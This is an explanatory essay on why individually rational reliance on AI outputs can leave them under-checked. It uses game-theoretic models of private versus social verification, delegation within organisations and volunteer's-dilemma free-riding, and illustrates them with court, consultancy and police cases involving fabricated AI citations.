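# How individually rational reliance on AI can leave its outputs under-checked

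## When it pays one person to check, and when it pays everyone

People who use an AI system's output, such as a summary, a piece of code or a legal citation, decide each time whether to check it before acting on it. The person who checks puts in all the time and effort, but much of the benefit goes to other people, who avoid an error they may never hear about. Choices that make sense for each person can therefore add up to less checking than the group would want. Economists have long studied the same problem in pollution and vaccination, and newer research studies it in the use of AI. Much of this newer research uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

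An analyst asks an AI system to summarise a company's accounts and pastes the summary into a memo. A manager forwards the memo, and a client buys shares because of it. If the summary contains a wrong figure, any of the three could have found it by opening the accounts. Checking would have taken the analyst perhaps ten minutes, but the analyst risks only some embarrassment, while the client could lose money.

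*Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. (2025), a case in a federal court in California, involved a chain of this kind. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who worked it into a brief without asking where the research came from. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a retired judge handling part of the dispute for the court, found the cited authorities persuasive, then looked them up and discovered that some were fictitious. The order struck the brief, made the two firms pay $31,100 and refused the client the disclosures she had sought, although she had done nothing wrong.

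*Verification*, or checking, is effort to find out whether an AI output is correct before using it or passing it on. *Reliance* is acting on an output, checked or not; the second firm would still have relied on the outline if it had looked up every case and found them sound. An *externality* is a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser, as the lost motion fell on the client. *Under-checking* is less verification than would be best once the losses of everyone affected count, which is not the same as little verification.

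### The rule for one person

Suppose that an output is wrong with probability *e*, that a check costs *c* and finds an existing error with probability *d*, and that an error which gets through costs the user *L*. On average a check saves the user *e* × *d* × *L*, so a user who cares only about their own costs should check when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same condition for readers of scientific papers, but also lets them ignore a paper, for a payoff of zero. A correct result is worth *V* to the reader, and an incorrect one does damage *D*. If the paper is wrong with probability *e*, trusting it yields (1 − *e*)*V* − *eD* on average. Verifying it yields (1 − *e*)*V* − *e*(1 − *d*)*D* − *c*, since only the errors that the check misses still do harm. The gain from verifying rather than trusting is therefore *edD* − *c*, as in the rule above.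 But verifying must also beat ignoring, and for a very unreliable paper it doesn't. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2, a perfect check and a checking cost of 0.2, readers verify papers whose chance of being correct is between 20% and 90%. They trust papers above that range and ignore those below it. So a person who checks few AI outputs may have stopped using the doubtful ones rather than be trusting them unchecked.

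*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The experiments measured overreliance, meaning how often participants agreed with the AI when it was wrong. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, where checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. In hard mazes, where checking took much less effort than solving, explanations reduced it. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow, and when a correct answer earned more money. These results support the rule that people check more when checking is easier and the stakes are higher, but they don't establish an exact threshold. Only the participants stood to lose from a wrong answer, so the experiments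 tested only the private calculation.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the finding to programmers who review code changes written by AI. When the consequence of a missed defect feels remote, skimming is the rational response, even for a reviewer who means to be careful.

### The rule for everyone

The social rule is the same as the user's, except that it counts the total loss from an error, including the user's, instead of the user's loss alone. Suppose a check costs $5 and finds 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs $1,000 in total, $200 of it to the user. Checking pays for the user when the error rate exceeds 5 / (0.8 × 200), or 3.125%, and for the group when it exceeds 5 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625%.

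| Error rate | A $5 check saves the user | A $5 check saves everyone | Worth it for the user | Worth it for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.00 | $40 | yes | yes |
| 2% | $3.20 | $16 | no | yes |
| 0.5% | $0.80 | $4 | no | no |

The middle row shows a case of under-checking. At an error rate of 2%, a thousand outputs contain 20 errors. Checking them all would cost the user $5,000, find 16 of the errors and avert $16,000 of losses, of which only $3,200 would have fallen on the user. Not checking therefore saves the user $1,800 and costs everyone else $12,800. The user need not be lazy, overconfident or ignorant of the error rate for this to happen. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reports a similar result for workers whose stakes differ from their employer's.

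The ratio between the two thresholds depends on how the loss is shared. Here the group loses five times what the user loses, so the private threshold is five times the social one. Lowering the cost of a check to $1 reduces the private threshold to 0.625% and the social one to 0.125%. This narrows the range of error rates in which under-checking occurs, but the ratio is still five to one.

The same gap appears when people choose how carefully to check, not just whether to. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an employee who approves AI work and may be fined if an audit exposes a defect. More effort costs more but lets fewer defects through. The employee minimises the cost of effort plus the expected fines, whereas society would minimise the cost of effort plus the damage. Xu and colleagues prove that the two choices coincide if the chance of an audit times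 the fine equals the damage that a defect does to others. In the example above, the user already bears $200 of the $1,000, so the expected fine would have to be $800 per missed error. With a 10% chance of an audit, that means a fine of $8,000. The proof assumes that the employee is risk-neutral and can pay the fine. At the other extreme, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes firms that face almost no liability for unverified output, and whose spending on verification falls towards the lowest feasible level.

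The social rule does not determine who should do the checking, and the effort required can differ greatly between people. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes a 237-page report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, which published it in July 2025. The report contained references to academic work that did not exist. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher who was not involved in the report, spotted the problem when he read that a law professor at the same university had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Rudge could notice this with almost no effort, whereas a consultant or civil servant would have had to look up the book, along with every other reference.

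Private checking can be excessive as well as insufficient. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) gives the general condition for a seller who decides how much of its pricing to open to verification. The seller adds verification until the last bit costs as much as it earns. That is too little if a bit more would, on balance, benefit buyers and other sellers who don't pay for it, and too much if a bit more would, on balance, harm them. Over-verification can happen when the evidence only persuades buyers to accept a higher price, because the seller then gains what the buyers lose and nobody avoids a mistake.

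*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about wages. When all firms verify their AI agents more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner had expected. If firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would then raise welfare. If they do share one, verification also makes losses less likely, which counts against a cut. So the example's conclusion depends on the assumption that AI errors do real damage to people other than the user. The California brief and the Australian report both fit that assumption.

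### Why a low rate of checking proves little

At the 0.5% error rate in the last row of the table, checking a thousand outputs would cost $5,000 and avert $4,000 of losses. The best policy for the group is therefore to check nothing and let all five errors through, including the four that checks would have found. If an AI system's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and its users stop checking, they have responded correctly. A collapse in checking, even when some wrong outputs reach clients, is not enough to show that outputs are under-checked.

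A more accurate system can leave the group worse off if it leads users to stop checking. Suppose the error rate is 4% and users check. Each output costs the group $13, of which $5 is for the check and $8 is for the errors it misses. If the error rate falls to 3%, checking no longer pays for the individual user, so users stop, and the expected loss per output rises to $30. The group remains worse off than it was at 4% until the error rate falls to 1.3%.

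In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) models users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. Suppose the AI's answer is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%, and that accepting it unchecked is the user's best option. An overreliance score that counts accepted wrong answers fully and partly correct ones at half weight would be 0.15 for this user, even though the user could not have chosen better in advance. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, the benefit lost compared with the best available choice. Regret is the right measure of one person's judgement, but it counts only the user's own benefit, so a user with zero regret can still fall in the middle row of the table.

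Showing that AI outputs are under-checked requires knowing how often they are wrong, how often checking catches the errors, and how much time or money checking takes. It also requires an estimate of how much everyone loses from the errors, which is usually the hardest to get.

### When other people's checking enters the calculation

So far the user has decided alone, but in the chain of analyst, manager and client, the value of each person's check depends on whether the others check. Say the error rate is 5%, the analyst and the manager would each lose $200 from an error, and neither knows whether the other has checked. If the other hasn't checked, a check is worth $8 and costs $5. If the other has, only 1% of outputs still contain an error, and a second, equally good and independent check is worth $1.60. So each would like to check only if the other doesn't. Checks like these are *strategic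 substitutes*, meaning that the more others check, the less reason a person has to do so.

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. "The analyst checks and the manager doesn't" is one, and so is the reverse. The two also have a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each checks with some probability between 0 and 1. Here each checks about 47% of the time, which makes a check worth exactly $5 to each of them, and neither checks in about 28% of cases. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) studies receivers of a message who may learn of one another's findings. Under the model's formula, two receivers who would each inspect 80% of the time on their own each inspect 44% of the time when they are certain to hear what the other finds.

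Checks can also be *strategic complements*, meaning that a person has more reason to check when others check more. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models people who verify AI-generated content and whose benefit from doing so rises with their neighbours' efforts. If neighbours' influence on each other is not too strong, there is exactly one equilibrium. For example, if two people each raise their effort by half a unit for every unit of the other's, both make twice the effort they would make in isolation. In this model, worse AI leads to less checking, the opposite of what the simple rule implies, because the model assumes that noisier content is harder or less rewarding to check.

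People may thus check less because they expect others to check, or because they see that others do not. Learning that colleagues are checking carefully should lead a person to check less in the first case and more in the second.

### Complacency, and the kinds of evidence

Rational under-checking differs from *automation complacency*, in which a person's attention drifts away from a machine that is usually right. *Examining Computer-Science Students’ Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code* describes complacency as insufficient monitoring while attention is elsewhere, and notes that it affects experts as well as novices. Complacency is psychological, and could occur even where the user bears the whole loss. Like under-checking, it is hard to establish. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, notes an argument that calling someone complacent requires showing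 that they looked less often than was optimal, and that this optimum is very hard to define in supervisory monitoring.

The evidence on under-checking comes from models, experiments, records of real work and surveys. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they hold in a particular office. In an experiment, the researcher sets the costs and losses and so can calculate how much checking would have been best, but the stakes are usually small and the participants are usually strangers.

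Records cover decisions with real stakes but seldom show why nobody checked. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, examined a report that West Midlands Police gave to a safety panel about visiting football fans. It cited a match that never took place, and one interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft's Copilot. The panel had first advised barring the fans eight days earlier, so the report cannot have caused that decision. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the force did not properly validate all of it. But Cooke also found confirmation bias in the force's assessment, and Cooke's letter does not establish whether anyone considered checking the match and decided against it. Researchers can use surveys to ask people for their reasons and to track the growing burden of verification at work, but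 surveys depend on people's own accounts of how often they check.

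## A model of one worker who delegates to AI inside an organisation

In the examples so far, the user already had an AI output and only had to decide whether to check it. An employee can often do the task by hand instead, and the employer usually has more at stake in the result than the employee. Huang and colleagues include both features in a model of a single worker.

The worker chooses a probability *r* of handing the task to AI, and an amount of effort *s* to spend on checking what comes back, both between 0 and 1. A worker who finds an error throws the output away and redoes the task by hand. The task can therefore succeed by three routes: the worker does it by hand and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. Let *h* be the worker's chance of success by hand, *a* the AI's chance, and *d*, as before, the chance that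 a check finds an error, which now rises with *s*. The overall chance of success is

(1 − *r*)*h* + *ra* + *r*(1 − *a*)*dh*.

Workers differ in two abilities. *Verification reliability*, written α, is skill at finding AI errors; for the same checking effort, a worker with a higher α finds more of them. *Execution efficiency*, written β, lowers the cost of doing the task by hand and changes no other cost or success rate. In the main example, the task costs the worker 5 × (1 − β) by hand and nothing when AI does it, checking costs *s*, and *d* = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*). Every worker succeeds by hand 75% of the time, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time.

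The worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and bears the full cost of the effort. The organisation gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears a cost equal to only 30% of the worker's, for instance through higher pay for heavier work. So turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the organisation, while checking costs the worker over three times what it costs the organisation. Huang and colleagues use the term *worker quality* for the organisation's payoff when the worker maximises their own payoff. In the basic model, AI can lower worker quality only because the two payoffs differ. If the worker and the organisation had the same stakes and costs, AI could never lower it, because AI only adds to the worker's options.

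### One worker, in numbers

Suppose a worker has β = 0.5 and doing the task by hand costs them 2.5. If they do it by hand, their payoff is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2, and the organisation's is 6.75. If they delegate without checking, the chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.65, but they avoid the cost of 2.5. Their payoff rises by 1.1 to 3.1, and the organisation's falls by 1.85 to 4.9.

Whether this worker checks depends on α. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5, or 8, to the worker, since redoing the task costs 2.5 and succeeds three times in four. The first bit of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α per unit and costs 1 per unit. The worker therefore checks only when 0.35 × 8 × 2α exceeds 1, or when α exceeds about 0.18. The same calculation with the organisation's stakes gives a threshold of about 0.02. When α is between these thresholds,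 the worker does no checking even though the organisation would benefit from some.

| α | Checking effort | AI errors found | Success rate | Worker's gain over manual work | Organisation's gain over manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | 1.17 | −0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 1.55 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 2.03 | 1.73 |

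The worker with α = 0.25 does check the AI's output, but too little for the organisation to do as well as it did without AI. The organisation breaks even only at an α of about 0.37. If the worker with α = 0.25 checked with full effort (*s* = 1), they would find a third of the AI's errors. This would leave the worker 0.13 worse off and the organisation 0.98 better off, which is enough to make delegation very slightly better for the organisation than manual work.

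### Why delegation switches abruptly

For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's payoff is *M* + *rG*, where *r* is the probability of delegating, *M* is the payoff from working by hand and *G* is the gain from delegating instead. Each extra percentage point of delegation changes the payoff by the same amount, so the worker always delegates if *G* is positive and never delegates otherwise.

A worker who won't check the AI's output gains *G* = 5 × (1 − β) − 1.4 by delegating, which is the cost of manual work minus the value of the ten percentage points of success lost. *G* is zero at β = 0.72. A worker at β = 0.71 delegates everything, for a gain of only 0.05, while a worker at β = 0.73 does everything by hand. Although the two have nearly the same ability, the first succeeds 65% of the time and the second 75%, and the organisation gets about 2.2 less from the first.

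The worker delegates without checking when α and β are both low, works manually when α is low and β is high, and delegates with checking when α is high enough. The switch between manual work and unchecked delegation is sharp because the model is linear in *r*. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty of 0.1 × *r*², which makes delegation more burdensome the more the worker does of it, non-checkers with β between 0.68 and 0.72 delegate some of the time. The change is then continuous but steep, so in an office it might still look sudden.

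### Whose quality rises and whose falls

Suppose the organisation considers a worker qualified if quality is at least 6.4. Without AI, quality is 6 + 1.5β, so only workers with β below about 0.27 are unqualified. One of them, with β = 0.2 and α = 0.5, scores 6.3 without AI and 6.9 with it. This worker's success rate drops slightly with AI, from 75% to 74%, but the organisation saves more on labour than it loses on errors. A worker with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1 drops from 6.75 to 4.9 with AI and becomes unqualified. AI thus favours workers who are good at checking over those who are good at doing the task.

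A better AI system can lower quality too. Consider a worker with α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, who does the task by hand with little effort. At an AI success rate of 65%, this worker avoids AI, and quality is 7.2. At 70%, the worker delegates without checking, because that saves 1 in effort and loses only 0.7 in success, and quality falls to 6.2. Quality returns to 7.2 only when the AI's success rate reaches about 74%. In the previous section, a better system did harm because users stopped checking it. This worker never checked the AI, and the organisation loses careful manual work instead. For someone who was already delegating unchecked, the same upgrade raises quality from 4.9 to 6.2. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier study of recruiters who screened job applicants with AI, has a related model in which a high-performing algorithm may yield worse combined output than a weaker one, because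 people have less reason to stay attentive.

Becoming a better checker can lower quality. A worker with β = 0.75 and α = 0.25 works by hand, with a quality of 7.13. If α rises to 0.26, the worker switches to AI, checks with moderate effort and finds 23% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls to 71% and quality to 6.26, below the standard. The extra skill is just enough to make AI worth using for the worker, but far too little to make it worth using for the organisation. Quality recovers once α passes about 0.38, so a short training course could lower quality even if a longer one would improve it.

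The worker's payoff doesn't include a penalty for falling below 6.4. A worker who expected to lose their job for that would have an extra reason to check the AI's output or keep working by hand.

### What the organisation can change

One of several responses Huang and colleagues consider is for the organisation to pass part of its own benefit from success to the worker. A bonus of 1 per success brings a non-checker with β = 0.71 back to manual work, and the organisation's payoff rises from 4.9 to 6.3 after paying the bonus. But a uniform bonus also goes to workers whose behaviour it doesn't change. A worker with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1 goes on delegating unchecked, and the organisation's payoff falls from 4.9 to 4.25.

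Huang and colleagues also let the organisation set a different bonus for each worker, and find larger gains. But in that version they add an assumption that bonuses improve motivation, which brings the organisation a return that grows with the square of the bonus. The cost of the bonus grows only in proportion to its size, so their assumptions guarantee that a large enough bonus will return more than it costs.

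If the organisation can observe checking, it can pay for it directly. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker with β = 0.5 starts checking at an α of 0.14 instead of 0.18. At α = 0.25, the organisation's loss from delegation shrinks from 0.94 to 0.57, including the cost of the reward. The organisation can also train the worker. In the example, improving α is usually a cheaper way to reach the standard than improving β, assuming a unit of either costs the same. But α and β are measured on different scales, so a real organisation would have to find out what each kind of training costs.

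Some experimental evidence suggests that incentives affect how much people rely on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) combines a theory of misaligned incentives with an experiment in which 180 people classified images with AI advice. Incentives that changed during the task reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of person and AI, while fixed incentives led participants to act strategically, which defeated the purpose of the incentives.

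Paying for correct results becomes expensive as AI improves. In the example with β = 0.5, if the AI's error rate fell from 35% to 3.5%, finding an error would have to be worth 80 to the worker instead of 8 for checking to start at the same α. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version for an employer who sees whether the submitted work is correct but not how hard anyone checked it. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules based on accuracy can slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by having the employer plant tasks with deliberately wrong AI answers and pay a bonus for each one the worker gets right, so the incentive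 depends on how many are planted.

### An application to radiologists

Huang and colleagues connect the model to real work using data from a medical experiment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under each condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. Huang and colleagues work through the data from one of these 33 radiologists.

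They count a case as a success only if the diagnosis matches the experts' on all 14 conditions that the AI system covers. After exclusions, 38 cases remain. Working alone, the radiologist succeeded in 44.7% of them and the AI system in 36.8%. The radiologist with AI succeeded in 39.5%. Under the formula for success, these figures imply that the radiologist found 9.3% of the AI's errors. From that and the time taken, they calculate an α of 0.108 and a β of 0.342. They then ask what stakes would make the observed amount of checking the best choice, and get the equivalent of 4,646 seconds, or about 77 minutes, of the radiologist's time per case. The model implies that, with those stakes, the radiologist would rather work without AI.

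The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate of how well this radiologist checks depends on a single X-ray. Huang and colleagues also adjust the data to fit the model. Recorded reading times were longer with AI than without it, but they attribute part of the time to handling the interface and subtract it, which leaves 117 seconds with AI and 173 without. They also drop the cases in which the radiologist replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one, 4.9% of the total, because the model does not allow for them.

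Huang and colleagues assume the organisation's stakes. Under those assumptions, the radiologist's quality is about 134, and a hospital that wanted 150 could reach it by making any one of three changes: raising α to 0.335, raising β to 0.479 or raising the AI's success rate from 36.8% to 43.2%. The researchers present this as an illustration of how to fit the model and don't claim that it tests whether the model is true.

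The experiment suggests a different explanation of what went wrong. The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average and slowed them by about 4%. Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Some participants in other parts of the experiment received bonuses for accuracy, but these made no significant difference. A rational worker who saves effort would weigh the evidence correctly and check more when more was at stake. So these data show that the quantities in the model can be estimated, but they don't support its explanation of why AI assistance disappoints.

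### Wrong beliefs, harder tasks and repeated checks

The basic model assumes that the worker knows how often the AI is right. Suppose the worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. The worker delegates unchecked, and the organisation's payoff falls from 7.2 to 4.9. This time the worker also loses 0.4. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds that workers who overrate AI can cut their own effort so much that they end up worse off than without AI. Underrating AI has milder effects. If workers think the success rate is 60%, non-checkers with a β of 0.58 or more go back to manual work, and both the gains and the losses from AI shrink.

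Learning how often the AI makes mistakes takes many audits. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates how many AI drafts a worker would have to audit, without finding a failure, to be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to stop checking. The number is about 3 divided by the highest acceptable error rate, or about 300 drafts if that rate is 1%. An employer who measures only the time saved won't notice that a worker trusts the AI too much, since that worker finishes sooner.

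Huang and colleagues also let task difficulty vary from 0 to 1. Harder tasks cost more to do and to check, and the AI's success rate falls faster with difficulty than the worker's. A worker with β = 0.5 and α = 0.25 then delegates everything, but checks only tasks with a difficulty between about 0.15 and 0.77. Errors in the easiest tasks are too rare to be worth looking for. The worker also leaves the hardest tasks unchecked, even though the AI is least accurate there and gets 70% wrong, because redoing one costs 5 and succeeds only half the time, so finding an error is worth little. Averaged over all difficulties, AI still raises the quality of some workers' output and lowers that of others, though the boundaries between these groups are smoother.

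Checking in several rounds changes even less. If each round has its own independent chance of finding an error, the rounds together behave like one longer check, and the earlier results carry over. This depends on the rounds being independent, but a person who misses an error because they don't know the subject will probably miss it again on a second reading.

The central result holds in all three variations: a worker can sensibly delegate, check too little and leave the organisation worse off. The exact thresholds change, however, and Huang and colleagues chose the default numbers to make the effects visible, so they aren't estimates for a real workplace.

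### From one worker to many

The model has one worker, so applying it to a firm means adding up separate decisions. If a hundred workers with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1 delegate without checking, together they gain 110 and the firm loses 185. If the AI makes the same mistake in many tasks, the expected total is unchanged, but the losses come together and may be harder for the firm to absorb.

The effect of an AI upgrade on a firm's total quality depends on its mix of workers. Suppose everyone has an α of 0.1 and β is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the share of workers who delegate rises from 72% to 86%. Quality falls by about 1 for each worker who switches but rises by 1.3 for each who was already delegating, so average quality rises by 0.8. If everyone had a β of 0.8, they would all give up manual work when the AI's success rate passed about 68%,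 and the same upgrade would lower average quality by 1. An abrupt change in one person's behaviour therefore produces an abrupt change in a firm only if its workers are similar or influence one another.

The model leaves out that influence, so each worker's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Learning how much colleagues check gives a worker no reason to check less. Hiring more workers multiplies the loss without making anyone less careful. The under-checking comes entirely from the gap between the worker's payoff and the organisation's, and would be just as bad per task in a firm with one employee. It is therefore not free-riding, which requires at least two people who would both benefit from a check on the same output.

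## Free-riding when several people could check

When two people would both lose from the same error, each has a new reason to skip the check, because the other might do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the general problem. One person can provide something for a whole group but would be better off if someone else did it, and everyone loses if nobody does. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) gives the example of animals that see a predator approaching. One alarm call protects them all, but calling is risky, so each animal does best if another one calls.

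### One output and several possible checkers

Suppose *N* people are about to use the same AI output, which is wrong with probability *e*. A check costs *c* and always finds an error, and each person loses *L* if an error gets through. Nobody can see whether anyone else has checked. Assume that *c* is less than *eL*, so any of them would check if they were alone.

Let *q* be the probability that each person skips the check. Someone who checks pays *c*. Someone who skips loses *L* only if the output is wrong and all *N* − 1 others skip too, so skipping costs *eL* × *q*^(*N* − 1) on average. In a mixed equilibrium the two costs must be equal, since otherwise everyone would choose the cheaper option. This gives

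*q* = (*c*/*eL*)^(1/(*N* − 1)),

and the probability that nobody checks is *q*^*N*, or

(*c*/*eL*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

With an error rate of 5%, a loss of $500 each and a $5 check, *c*/*eL* is 0.2.

| People | Chance that each skips | Expected number of checks | Chance that nobody checks | Group's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | $5 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.60 | 4.0% | $10 |
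| 5 | 66.9% | 1.66 | 13.4% | $25 |
| 10 | 83.6% | 1.64 | 16.7% | $50 |

The group becomes less safe as it grows because each person decides whether to check based on the chance that nobody else has. An unchecked output costs each person $25 on average, so a $5 check breaks even when that chance is 20%, whatever the size of the group. In a pair, each person therefore skips 20% of the time, and both skip 4% of the time. In a group of ten, any nine people all skip 20% of the time, and the tenth adds little protection because each person skips 84% of the time. As the group grows further, the chance that nobody checks approaches 20%. The expected number of checks per output barely changes, but the checks are spread at random across more people, so three people may check one output and nobody the next.

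Each person's expected cost is $5, whether they work alone or in a group of any size, since checking for certain costs $5 and skipping is no better. A group of ten therefore bears $50, about $8 of it in checks and $42 in losses from errors, when a single check would have cost $5. Diekmann also notes that payoffs in the mixed equilibrium are very low. People outside the group, such as a client who receives the output, are worse off than if one analyst had worked alone, because a team of ten lets one in six errors through and a lone analyst would have caught them all.

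Members may even gain from a larger group if some can check with less effort than others. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that when volunteering takes more effort for some people than for others, a larger group can raise or lower the chance of success but never lowers average welfare. A larger group is more likely to include someone like Chris Rudge, who noticed the invented book in the Deloitte report with almost no effort.

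The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always checks and the others never do. Archetti points out that these require coordination, and describes Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups and take turns watching for predators. Ten colleagues who took turns would each pay 50 cents per output on average and miss nothing. People in the same office might manage this, but strangers using the same AI-written software package probably won't.

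The result depends on *c* being less than *eL*. If an error cost each of the ten people only $50, an unchecked output would cost each of them $2.50 on average, and nobody would pay $5 to check it, although a check would save the group $25 on average. The result also assumes that a check costs the same however many people do one. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) lets the cost fall as more people volunteer, as it might if reviewers split a list of citations between them. For some values, the mixed equilibrium is then more efficient than the one in which people choose with certainty.

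### When a check can miss the error

If one check always finds the error, a second is a waste. With less reliable checks, a second one has some value. Suppose each check finds an error half the time, independently of the others. The first check then saves the person who does it $12.50 on average, the second $6.25 and the third $3.13. In a pair, both people check whatever the other does, and they miss 25% of errors, compared with 50% for one person alone. In general, everyone checks when

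*e* × *d* × *L* × (1 − *d*)^(*N* − 1) > *c*,

where *d* is again the chance that a check finds the error. The left side is what a check is worth to a person after everyone else has already checked.

The condition fails with three people. Each of them checks about 74% of the time, and together they miss 25.3% of errors. Five people miss 31.8% and ten miss 36.1%, more than a pair but less than one person. If checks instead find 80% of errors, one person misses 20% and a pair about 6%, but a group of eight or more misses slightly more than one person.

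Unreliable checks also lead to too little checking, even when people agree on who should check. Suppose an error costs ten people $500 each, and each check costs $5 and has a 50% chance of catching it. The group would gain from five checks, since even the fifth saves it an expected $7.81. But each person counts only their own $500, so two will check willingly and a third won't, because they would pay $5 to save themselves an expected $3.13. Taking turns therefore solves the problem only when one check is enough.

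### Errors that take time to find

People also choose how much effort to put into checking. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) models a team whose members each monitor a system for errors and all suffer a penalty if it crashes. Each member chooses how likely they are to miss an error, and lowering that chance takes more effort. As the team grows, every member checks less carefully. Cheng proves that a crash still becomes less likely if the marginal effort needed to lower a member's chance of missing an error falls by more than 1% when that chance rises by 1%. If it falls by less than 1%, a crash becomes more likely.

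As an example of the borderline case, suppose that anyone searching for an error has about a 10% chance of finding it in each minute, however long the search has already lasted, and that a minute costs 50 cents. With the same $500 loss and 5% error rate, a person working alone would search for 16 minutes and miss 20% of errors. Ten people would also search for 16 minutes in total, or less than two minutes each, and would also miss 20%. If they took everyone's losses into account, they would search for 39 minutes in total and miss 2%. A bigger team is therefore no less reliable in this case, but its total search falls further short of what would be best for the team.

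Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, derives an equivalent condition for voters who investigate a claim and share what they find with their contacts. More connections make people better informed about easy facts, which they tend to find quickly if they find them at all. More connections make people less informed about hard facts, where the chance of finding the fact in the next minute rises as the search goes on. An invented citation is probably easy in this sense, since a quick search usually exposes it. A wrong assumption in a financial model may become visible only after someone has spent an hour understanding the model. If so, sending an AI-written report to more people would expose more of its fake citations and fewer of its bad assumptions.

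Ginzburg notes that laboratory tests of the volunteer's dilemma confirm that each person volunteers less in larger groups, but typically have not found that larger groups fail more often. Ginzburg suggests that volunteering in an experiment takes some attention and so succeeds only with some probability, in which case a larger group could do better or worse. This explanation would fit the results, but it is hard to refute because it allows both outcomes.

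### When every part has to be right

In the volunteer's dilemma, one good check is enough. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* calls this kind of case *best shot*, because only the greatest effort counts. It compares this with *total effort*, where efforts add up, and *weakest link*, where the least effort determines the result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had earlier studied how these differences affect the supply of public goods.

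The outcome depends on the weakest link when five people each write one part of a report with AI and a single fabricated reference would discredit all of it. Nobody can free-ride, because nobody else will check their part, but they may still skip the check if they expect the others to skip theirs. Suppose each part is wrong 40% of the time, a $5 check always puts it right, and an error anywhere costs each writer $50. If the other four have checked their parts, checking the fifth saves its writer $20 on average. If none of them has, the report will probably fail anyway, and the check saves only $2.59, less than it costs. Everyone checking and nobody checking are therefore both equilibria. These checks are strategic complements, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma they are substitutes.

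Varian shows that if people are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size. If effort is more burdensome for some people than for others, the person with the least to gain relative to that burden determines reliability. Reliability then falls as the group grows, because a larger group is likely to include someone even more reluctant.

When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to their cost does all the checking, and everyone else free-rides. That person may not be the one who can check most cheaply. A law partner who would lose $5,000 from an error, and whose time costs $5 a minute, has more reason to check than a junior who would lose $200 and whose time costs $1 a minute. The partner therefore does the checking, even though each minute costs five times as much.

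Many tasks lie between these cases. Archetti finds that a group of 20 is most likely to fail when it needs an intermediate number of volunteers. Small changes in the burden of volunteering can then make a drastic difference. Groups that decide by vote have a similar problem. *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (2003) shows that jurors in a larger jury have less reason to pay attention in court, so the jury may reach worse decisions. The same could happen to a panel that votes on whether to accept an AI system's work.

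### Why redundant guards can reduce security

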